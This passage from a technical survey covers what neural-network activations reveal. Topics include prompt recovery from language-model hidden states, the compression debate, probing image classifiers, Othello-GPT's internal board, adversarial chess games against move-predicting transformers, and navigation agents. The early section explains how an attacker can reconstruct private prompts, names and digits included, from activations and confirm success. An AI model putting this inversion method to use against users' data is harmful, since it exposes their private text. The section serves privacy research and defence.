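Suppose the toy model has w = 0.6 and someone has observed the activations 1 and 2.6. The algorithm tries each word in first position, which would give 1, 2 or 4, and only "a" matches. It keeps "a" and tries each word in second position, which would give 1.6, 2.6 or 4.6. Only "b" matches, so the prompt was "a b". For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, the search takes at most T × V trials. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most about a million trials, whereas trying whole prompts would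 take about 10⁹⁴.

In practice SIPIT needs far fewer trials, because it uses gradients to estimate which token vector would produce the observed activation and tries nearby tokens first. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts without an error after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It also recovered random strings of tokens faster than ordinary sentences, so its success does not come from guessing likely text.

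Having the activations at every position makes the task much easier. If w is 0.5, "b b" and "c a" have the same activation at the second word, but their activations at the first word are 2 and 4, so the algorithm can tell them apart. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm that uses only the last activation.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a different search method on GPT-2 Small. Whereas SIPIT tests a real token at every step, their method first adjusts a continuous vector step by step, then checks the tokens closest to it and takes the first one that reproduces the observed activation. With up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts without an error. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. They credit the longer candidate list for the improvement,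 but in another of their tests 2,000 steps with the shorter list gave about 84%, so the extra steps seem to account for roughly half of the gain. On 100 of the same texts, SIPIT made no errors and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 seconds for their method.

Most of the errors involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. The search rarely missed names, technical terms and digits, which are often the sensitive part of a text. A wrong token does not reproduce the observed activation, and it also causes mismatches at every later position. By the end of a text, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones, so an attacker can tell without knowing the prompt whether a recovery worked.

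Noise in the activations can prevent recovery, but it can also make the model less useful. SIPIT tolerates errors in the activations up to half the distance between the two closest candidates. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026), an inverter recovered 94% of GPT-2 texts exactly from the full sequence of activations, but none after Bell added noise that was strongest in the entries with the least effect on the model's predictions. However, none of the 1,536 noise settings that Bell tested on single activations kept both the model moderately useful and the text moderately private.

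### Collisions in real models

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked directly for collisions, which they counted as two prompts whose last-token activations were within 0.000001 of each other. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code through six models, compared all pairs, about 5 billion, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a harder test, they took ten prompts with very similar activations and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

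In one test, activations kept information that the next prediction didn't need. Researchers put 10,000 different passages in front of the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". The last-token activations still differed. In Mistral-7B, the smallest distance between any two of them grew from 0.012 in the first layer to 3.5 in the last.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured similar distances in Llama and Qwen models and found that they grow mostly because the activation vectors get longer. When divided by the average vector length, the distances stayed roughly stable from layer to layer, so growth in these distances is not evidence that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss also measured how far the activation moves per changed token. For the pairs of prompts hardest to separate, this distance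 shrank as prompts got longer.

The theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of that length than possible activations, and some prompts must produce the same activation. Nearly all of these prompts are strings of random tokens, so possibly no two texts that people write ever produce the same activation.

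Coarser rounding can cause collisions, depending on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead, and found none at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deepest layers. Rounding the activations merges those that lie close together, while rounding the weights gives a slightly different network whose activations are still finely graded.

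The proof also doesn't cover networks with non-analytic parts, such as the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero. All 18 current language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth functions instead. Von Strauss points out that the proof doesn't cover common training techniques either, such as clipping large gradients and computing in low precision. For real models, the evidence is therefore the theorem plus the failed searches for collisions.

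### What a single activation yields in practice

A decoder that has only the last token's activation does much worse than SIPIT. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models, took the last layer's activation at the last token, and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole text from it. The training budget was about 24 hours on one H100 chip. On web text, the share of tokens that the decoder got right fell quickly with length:

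| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

In Badger's own small transformers, the decoder got 5.0% of 512 tokens right with a trained model and 4.7% with an untrained one, so training does not account for all of the 5%.

The low scores could be due to the decoder. To test this, Badger trained other networks to pack a text into one activation. For the best of these networks, the decoder trained alongside it recovered 92% of 512 tokens, and a new decoder trained afterwards on the frozen network recovered 77%. Training a decoder on a frozen network can therefore recover most of a text when the activation stores it in a form that is easy to decode, but it may still miss text stored in other forms.

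Badger's explanation is that predicting the next word usually takes only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make the model encode the entire text in its last activation. This is especially true of a transformer, because the earlier tokens keep their own activations and later layers can retrieve information from them through attention.

These results are compatible with the theorem. The last activation identifies the text but, like the encrypted message that Xu and colleagues describe, gives a limited decoder little usable information about it. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the information is missing. That is right in Shannon's sense, but the theorem also applies to networks with random weights, so injectivity cannot show that a network has learned anything. The theorem does support an earlier argument by Pimentel and colleagues,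 who had to assume that different sentences produce different activations. It establishes this for left-to-right models, though not for BERT, in which attention runs in both directions.

### What a convolutional layer passes on

In a convolutional image classifier, each layer slides small filters across a grid of positions. Each filter computes one number from each patch it covers, for instance a patch of 3 by 3 positions. If the layer's input has 128 numbers per position, a 3 by 3 patch contains 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 numbers, and a layer with 128 filters turns them into 128.

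Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of such a patch a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output at that spot. They studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every convolutional layer except those on shortcut connections, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, fitted a linear decoder, and computed R² on patches from 8,000 other images. They repeated this with random weights in place of the layer's trained ones, to measure how much of the result comes from the layer's shape alone. To find out what a layer of the same size could achieve, they also used weights trained together with the decoder to reconstruct the patch.

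Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, seven networks started with an R² close to 1.0 and ended with one of only 0.1 to 0.4 at the deepest layer. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2 and 0.79 in EfficientNet-B0. Weights trained for reconstruction gave a higher R² than both the classifier's weights and random ones in nearly every layer, so the classifiers passed on less of the input than they could have.

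Depth is not the best explanation for the decline. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, and divided this number by the number of filters. They call the result effective compression. Its rank correlation with R² ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. The correlation between depth and R² was as strong as −0.97 in VGG16, which repeats one type of layer, but only −0.28 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, which alternate between narrow and wide layers. Four layers of ResNet50 illustrate this. All four turn 1,152 numbers into 128:

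| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

GoogLeNet is an exception, since there depth (−0.81) predicted R² better than effective compression (−0.55).

Training the weights made little difference. Spiridonov and colleagues added four networks trained on smaller images, and in 10 of the 13 networks, trained weights preserved slightly less of the patch than random weights. The average difference ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18. Wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more from the layers that compress, so the R² values are lower bounds, but using these decoders rarely changed whether trained or random weights preserved more.

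All these scores measure how well each layer's own input can be recovered, not how much of the original photograph is left. A deep layer can preserve nearly all of its input even if earlier layers have removed most of the picture. Results from the smaller networks suggest that this happens. In VGG16, the last layer's R² was 0.98 after training to sort images into 10 classes and 0.75 after training on 100 classes. The gap was just as large when the probed layer had random weights, so the 10-class network's score is probably higher because the layer's inputs are simpler, not because the layer preserves them better.

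A low score can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating how much information a layer loses. When a 3-by-3 filter moves one position at a time, most positions contribute to nine outputs, and the decoder uses only one of them. A layer that turns each patch of 1,152 numbers into 128 may have 128 numbers per position in both its input and its output, so the layer as a whole need not lose anything. ResNets also have shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, so information can bypass a layer that would drop it.

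### The dispute over compression

Researchers have long disputed whether networks learn by discarding information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to classify all 4,096 patterns of 12 bits. During training, they tracked how much information each layer contained about the input and about the correct label. Both amounts rose at first. Then, over a much longer period, the information about the input fell while the information about the label stayed high. They called this second period the compression phase, attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches, and thought it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit.

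Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each unit's output, which lies between −1 and 1, into 30 equal bins, and their measurement depended on this choice. Without rounding, a network of this kind nearly always gives all 4,096 input patterns different activations, so the information about the input would nearly always stay at the maximum of 12 bits.

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) argue that the compression came from the combination of the bins and the units' hyperbolic tangent function. If a single unit computes tanh(wx) from a normally distributed input x and w is small, all outputs lie near zero and fall into a few bins. As w grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two outermost bins, so the measured information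 drops to about one bit. The function itself loses no information, because different inputs always give different outputs. With ReLU units, the measured information kept rising as w grew.

In full networks, Saxe and colleagues found compression with tanh but not with ReLU. Networks that did not compress could still perform well on new data, and compression also appeared when each training step used all the data instead of a random batch. According to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022), the original pair replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases.

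Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round every activation to 8 bits as they run. Because the rounding is part of the network, they could compute the information exactly instead of estimating it. The output layer showed compression in every experiment, but among the hidden layers only the last one did, and only with tanh. The original result was therefore not purely an artifact of binning, but it does not hold for hidden layers in general. Networks with many units per layer lost no information even at this low precision, which makes a general compression phase unlikely in language models, whose activations have thousands of entries.

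The narrower claim that networks lose information about task-irrelevant inputs during training has better support. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on some inputs that mattered for the task and others that did not. Information about the irrelevant inputs fell while the network was fitting the data, rather than in a separate later phase, although total information about the input could rise.

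### How depth changes what a probe can read

A layer can preserve all the information in its input and still change how much of it a probe recovers. For example, a layer might receive a class label c and a detail of the picture d, each 1 or −1 at random, and output 3c and 0.01d. Dividing by 3 and 0.01 recovers both exactly. A ridge regression probe would need a weight of 100 on the second entry to predict d exactly, but with 1,000 examples and a penalty of λ = 1, the weight is only 10/1.1, or about 9. The R² is 0.17 for d and almost 1 for c. Rescaling every entry to the same variance before fitting the probe solves the problem here, but not when a faint signal is spread over entries that also carry strong ones.

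Image classifiers show both effects. The class of the picture becomes easier to read with depth, as in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50. Other researchers have reconstructed whole pictures from a single layer. Spiridonov and colleagues summarise that work as showing that early layers keep photographic detail, while later ones keep more and more of what stays the same when the details change. This suits a classifier, which should give the same answer wherever a dog appears in the picture. The best layer to probe therefore depends on the target, with the exact colour of one spot easiest to read near the input and the kind of object near the output.

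Each layer of a transformer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a fact that takes several steps to compute cannot appear in the first layer. Activations near the last layer have to support next-token prediction, which may make other information harder to decode. Many targets are therefore easiest to decode in intermediate layers, but the best layer varies by target. For example, the best layer for detecting whether a statement is true may differ from the best layer for detecting whether the model is being tested.

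### What the activation at each token can reflect

In most current language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so two prompts that start with the same words have identical activations in every layer until the first token that differs. For example, the activations at "bat" are the same in "The bat flew away" and "The bat broke in two", so no probe there can tell whether the word means the animal or the club. The activations can differ from the next word onward.

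The same limit applies to names of several tokens. At "Paris" in "Paris Hilton", the activation cannot reflect that the text is about a person. At "Hilton", attention has to bring in "Paris" before an MLP can retrieve facts about the person. A probe for the person's year of birth should therefore read the activation at the last token of the name, after the very first layers. Before attention has combined the tokens, a good score would have to come from the last token alone, for example from a surname that was common in one country or period.

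The layer at which a fact becomes decodable also matters for two-step questions. To complete "The mother of the author of *Frankenstein* is" step by step, a model must first identify Mary Shelley and then look up her mother. Suppose the model has 32 layers and the author becomes decodable at layer 20. Only the remaining 12 layers can then use this fact, so if the weights that link people to their mothers are in layer 15, the second step fails. Adding tokens does not help by itself, because a later token can read the author's name from the earlier activation only in layers after the 20th. But if the model writes the name out, the name becomes an input token that every layer can use. A late peak for the intermediate fact therefore suggests that the model may store both facts and still be unable to combine them in one pass.

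### Choosing a layer and a position

For a model whose attention only looks back, these limits suggest where to place a probe:

| Target | Position to read |
|---|---|
| The meaning of a word, given the text before it | The last token of the word |
| A fact about a named person or place | The last token of the name |
| A property of the whole prompt | The last token of the prompt |
| The exact wording of a long prompt | Every token |

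What a result means also depends on whether the activations are taken from the end of a name or the end of the prompt. A good score at the end of a name shows that the model retrieves the fact without being asked, because it has not yet processed any question that follows. At the end of the prompt, the model may have retrieved the fact in response to the question.

Testing a probe on the tokens before the first one that bears on the target is a useful control, because it should perform no better than chance there. If it does better, the earlier tokens predict the target, for example because true statements in the dataset tend to start with different words from false ones.

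Researchers have to search for the best layer separately for each target, and the full curve of scores by layer is more useful than its peak alone. If the score is already high in the vectors that enter the first layer, the token itself can explain it. If the score rises over the next few layers, the network has added context or knowledge from its weights. In convolutional networks, the number of entries changes from layer to layer, which can distort the curve, as it did for ResNet-50.

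The best layer for decoding can be a poor one for interventions. The last layer's output at a token affects only the prediction of the next token, because no later attention step uses it. Changing that output at the last token of a name cannot affect the answer to a question several words later, even if a probe can decode the relevant fact from it perfectly.

A low probe score at the last token is weak evidence that the model lacks the information at that point in the text. The information may still be at an earlier token, where later tokens can access it, so a researcher who wants to show that it is absent must also probe the earlier positions.

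## A game board inside a model that saw only moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer only on lists of Othello moves, then probed its activations for the board position. The moves determine the position, so the labels are certain and a probe could in principle reach 100% accuracy.

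### The game and the model

The game starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that at least one of the opponent's discs lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All discs trapped this way change colour. A player without a legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

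Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. If White replies with C6, the same disc lies between white discs on C6 and E4 and turns white again. D5 does not appear in the list of moves, "C5, C6".

The model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million weights, and it represents each token as 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The token vectors are random before training, so the model starts with no information that C5 is next to C6. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. Because the moves are random, knowing the rules helps to predict them but knowing strategy doesn't.

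On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. A second model had an error rate of 5.17%. It was trained on human championship games, of which only about 140,000 were available. To test whether the first model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was 0.02%.

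### Probing for black, white and empty

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, using the activation at the latest move. Always guessing "empty", the most common state, gives an accuracy of 0.46 according to Garg, or an error of 54%. The probes had these error rates, in percent:

| After layer | Linear, untrained model | Linear, trained model | Nonlinear, untrained model | Nonlinear, trained model |
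|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probes did only a few points better on the trained model than on the untrained one, and their error never fell below 20%. A probe with one hidden layer had an error as low as 1.7% on the trained model but about 26% on the untrained one, so the hidden layer could not compute the board by itself from the traces of the moves that a random network preserves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

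### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels.

The example above shows how the labels differ:

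| Moves so far | Next to move | D4 | D4, relabelled | D5 | D5, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| C5, C6 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |

A disc that isn't flipped, like the one on D4, still switches between "mine" and "yours" with every turn. These relative labels suit a model that predicts the moves of both sides, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player to move and which to the opponent. The model can use one rule for every position, instead of one for Black's turns and another, with the colors swapped, for White's.

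The relation between the two sets of labels also explains the original probe results. For an occupied square, let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, let p be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then

m = c·p, and therefore c = m·p.

If the activations contain m and p as separate entries, a linear probe can read m, but it cannot multiply m by p to get the colour. This is the XOR problem again, with 1 and −1 in place of the two bits. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so it also succeeds with the black/white labels.

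The accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' linear black/white probes, which levelled off at about 75%, supports this account. A probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on the 46% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 54%, or 73% in total.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same pattern in a separately trained 8-layer model. With the mine/yours labels, accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 98.3% after the fourth and 99.5% after the sixth, but with black/white labels it never exceeded 75.8%. Both groups also found that some attention heads, which copy information between tokens, attend to every second move and so collect one player's moves. Nearly all heads in the third and fourth layers of Hazineh and colleagues' model did this.

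Whether a square is empty is easier to compute, because a square is occupied from the moment its token appears in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy from the vectors that enter the first layer, and with 98.9% accuracy after that layer's attention step.

A standard linear probe learns a separate set of weights for every square and state. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, showed that these weights share a structure. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and computes the score of state c on square s as

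score(s, c) = rₛᵀ M(h) f꜀,

where M(h) is a matrix whose entries are weighted sums of the activation h. They could recover the directions of the linear probes from the parameters of this one. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, compared the two kinds of probe on Othello-GPT. The structured probe reached 99.2% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, and the ordinary linear probe 99.4% with 98,304. The model therefore seems to encode the board as combinations of "which square" and "whose disc", and not as 192 unrelated facts.

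### Editing the board

To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read a different position. They picked one square, for example one with a white disc, and a target board B′ on which that disc was black. They then adjusted the activation x at the latest move by gradient descent on the probe's loss L, leaving the probe p unchanged:

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

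Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers bring in information about the original board from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last. Editing five layers worked best. Layers before that did not yet represent the board reliably, and starting later left too few layers to compute new moves from the edited board.

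Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single vector addition at each layer. Their probe's weights give a direction for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, and they steered the model by adding the direction for the state they wanted.

Both groups scored the edits the same way. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves in that set plus the legal moves missing from it. Each test had 1,000 cases.

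| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, disc changes colour | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Addition, disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Addition, disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to predict moves. Damaging the activations could make the predictions worse, but would be very unlikely to make them match the exact set of legal moves on a specific different board. The unreachable boards strengthen the evidence because the model cannot have seen them in training.

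The edits do not work in every layer. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time and compared the model's output with its output for the board position the edit was meant to imitate. Edits in the middle layers had the largest effect, and edits in the last two layers had none, even though the probe is about as accurate there as in any other layer. The model has probably finished using the board to compute moves by then.

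Hazineh and colleagues also trained a model with a single layer and a single attention head, which still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Single-layer models encoded the board about as well as the first layer of deeper models did, but editing the encoded board had no effect. They infer that shallow models don't use the board. But the test cannot show this, because the edit comes after the only layer, so no later layer remains to compute moves from the edited board.

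Late in the game, the model may not need the whole board to find legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete position, and this became more common as the game went on. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could often be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and the board seems to influence the result even when another method would be enough.

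### How far a record of placements goes

A probe for the board can score well without any flips. Empty squares are easy, and many discs still have the colour with which they arrived. Garg calculated how far such simple descriptions go, using three that build on one another:

| What the description contains | Accuracy for black/white/empty |
|---|---|
| The square's position and the move number | 0.62 |
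| Also whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far away the last move was | 0.66 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 |

The last description amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. It identifies the empty squares and is right about 64% of the discs. With 0.80 as the floor, or 0.81 for the mine/yours labels, the probes that Garg trained on Othello-GPT compare as follows:

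| Probe | Accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | −30% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 45% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe scores below the floor, so it provides no evidence that the model computes flips. The nonlinear probe's 45% of the headroom is a low estimate, because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. It reached 89% accuracy, while Li and colleagues reported 98.3%, which would be about 91% of the headroom. The linear mine/yours probe reached 92% of the headroom, so the activations contain the results of most flips in a form that a weighted sum can read.

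Cao and colleagues confirmed this with a more direct comparison. They collected 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and paired each with another legal move, by the same player in the same position, that does not flip that disc. For the disc's square, the probe's score for "mine" minus its score for "yours" differed by an average of 14 between the two moves, which is very large on a logarithmic scale of odds. All earlier moves were identical within each pair, so general features of the game cannot explain the difference.

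The floor does not show how the model computes the flips. The model might apply one procedure along every line of the board, or it might use a large collection of special cases that together almost always give the right answer. Either could produce an average accuracy of 99%, but a collection of special cases is more likely to fail in rare positions.

### Rules for particular squares

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such special cases in the MLP neurons, each of which computes one number in the middle of the feed-forward step. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs just flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer with an R² above 0.7. In a typical rule,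 one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern and compared positions where only that pattern applied with positions where only the second did. Outside the central 4 by 4 squares, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with the first pattern and 8% of those with the second. The neurons therefore do some of what their rules describe. But the model still ranked legal moves above illegal ones in more than 99% of positions, so other parts of the network must perform much of the same computation.

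These findings suggest that the model relies on many special-case rules, at least when it computes moves from the board. Many of its neurons detect a pattern in one place, whereas a programmer would write one rule for all squares and directions. However, about half of the neurons in the layer don't fit any short rule, and together they could perform a more general computation.

### Other models and other training data

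In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary text often hurt performance.

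Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear map that turns one model's activations into another's, rather than probing for the board, and found cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.97 after the mapping. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the probes gave. That conclusion is doubtful, because the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, models with so little training still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time, so the models did not share an accurate board. Any two networks that record the same list of moves would also have something in common. The study does show that other architectures can learn to make legal moves, which is a weaker result.

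The training data matter more than the architecture. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model accepts the same continuations after different orders of moves that lead to the same position, as it should if it tracks the position. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 out of 1, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Yet in the original probing study, a nonlinear probe had read the championship model's board with an error of only 9.4%. A model's activations can therefore encode a mostly correct board while its predictions still depend on the order of moves that led to it.

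Even a model that tracks the board may not use that information for a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports on models that chose legal Othello moves almost every time. After further training on small sets of examples with arbitrary outputs, the models generalized to new inputs in ways that did not follow the structure of the board. This result is compatible with the successful edits, which concern the task the model was originally trained on.

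### Adversarial chess games

An average over ordinary games is weak evidence about rare positions, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, deliberately searched for failures in chess. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that a model is unsound.

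Researchers trained 24 transformers on lists of chess moves, using six datasets and four training methods. An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each model played 1,000 games, starting from openings in its own training data.

None of the models was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves in 99.75% to 99.98% of ordinary test positions, but the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against the standard model trained on 10 million random games. An opponent that moved at random led the same model to an illegal move in 67% of games. Some models also failed abruptly once a game grew longer than any in their training data, so part of the failure rate reflects the game's length rather than the position.

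The standard model trained on 16 million human games failed much less often, in just under 40% of games. This advantage shrank when games began with random legal moves, and after 30 such moves by each player, the adversary succeeded in 86% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that training on good play keeps a model close to familiar positions, which hides gaps in what it has learned about the rules.

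They also probed the chess models for the board, as earlier studies had done. A linear probe assigned each square to one of 13 classes: six kinds of piece in two colours, or empty. If the models use this board to choose moves, then causing the probe to decode it wrongly should lead to illegal moves. To test this, a second adversary picked the moves that made the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. It caused the standard model trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 54% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. Errors in the decoded board rarely explained the illegal moves. In the standard models trained on the three largest datasets, only 14% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the decoded board. Training a model to predict the board along with the next move barely improved its ability to avoid illegal moves.

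Balogh and Jelasity also compared the small change to the activation that most affects the probe with the one that most affects the next move. The two changes were in almost perpendicular directions in every model. They conclude that the decoded board has little or no causal role in most of the models.

The evidence does not support that conclusion, because the experiments probed only the last layer. The model uses that layer's output directly to predict the next token, so a board representation would have to influence the move in earlier layers. In Othello, too, edits to the middle layers had an effect, but edits to the last two layers did not. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular by default. The experiments do establish that the model can make a move that is illegal on the board the probe decodes, so an accurate board probe does not guarantee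 legal play.

### Rule violations in Othello

Cao and colleagues also had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 full games, drawing each move at random according to the model's probabilities instead of taking the most probable one. In 885 of the games, every move was legal. This implies an illegal move in about 0.2% of turns, some twenty times the rate for the model's top choices. The original 0.01% is therefore accurate only for the model's top choices, not for its full set of predictions.

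They then tested whether a rule violation can be decoded from the activations. For each position, they recorded the activation after the real move and after illegal substitutes. An illegal move was either onto an occupied square, onto an empty square without trapping a disc, or one that only the opponent could have made. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with an AUC of 0.94. The legal and illegal examples shared all earlier moves, so the probe could not separate them by game history alone. It could have used the square played, since the centre fills up early and a late move there is usually illegal. A baseline using only the square and the move number would show how much of the 0.94 this explains.

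A second detector works without labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the activations at successive moves, compares it with the usual distance at that stage of the game, and averages over the four moves before and after. These distances tend to be shorter from an illegal move onward. The detector reached an AUC of 0.68, or 0.75 when Cao and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into a larger set of mostly inactive features. It did best on moves that trap no disc (0.76) and worst on moves onto occupied squares (0.60). On the original activations, at the threshold that best balanced missed illegal moves against false alarms, it also flagged 37% of legal moves, so it would be of little use for detecting illegal moves in practice.

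## The surroundings of an agent

Othello-GPT received every move, which is enough to determine the whole board. A robot in an unfamiliar building senses only a small part of its surroundings at any moment and has to combine many observations to work out the rest.

### Agents without vision

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in virtual copies of real houses. At each step, an agent moves forward 25 cm, turns 10 degrees to either side, or stops. It receives only the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading relative to the start, so it can detect a wall only when a step does not change its position as expected.

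Each agent's network is an LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input one step at a time and carries a fixed-size memory, here 3,072 numbers, from each step to the next. The memory starts each run empty. The agents earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and nothing in their training or design referred to maps.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of runs in houses they had not been trained in. Wijmans and colleagues scored efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the path taken, counting failed runs as zero. The agents averaged 62.9%, compared with 83% for an agent with a depth camera. A simple program that headed for the goal and followed any wall in the way scored 46%, even with a hint at each wall about which way to turn. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until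 the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

A linear probe on the memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy when it used only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers. An agent can detect a collision by comparing two successive positions, so this result requires only a very short memory.

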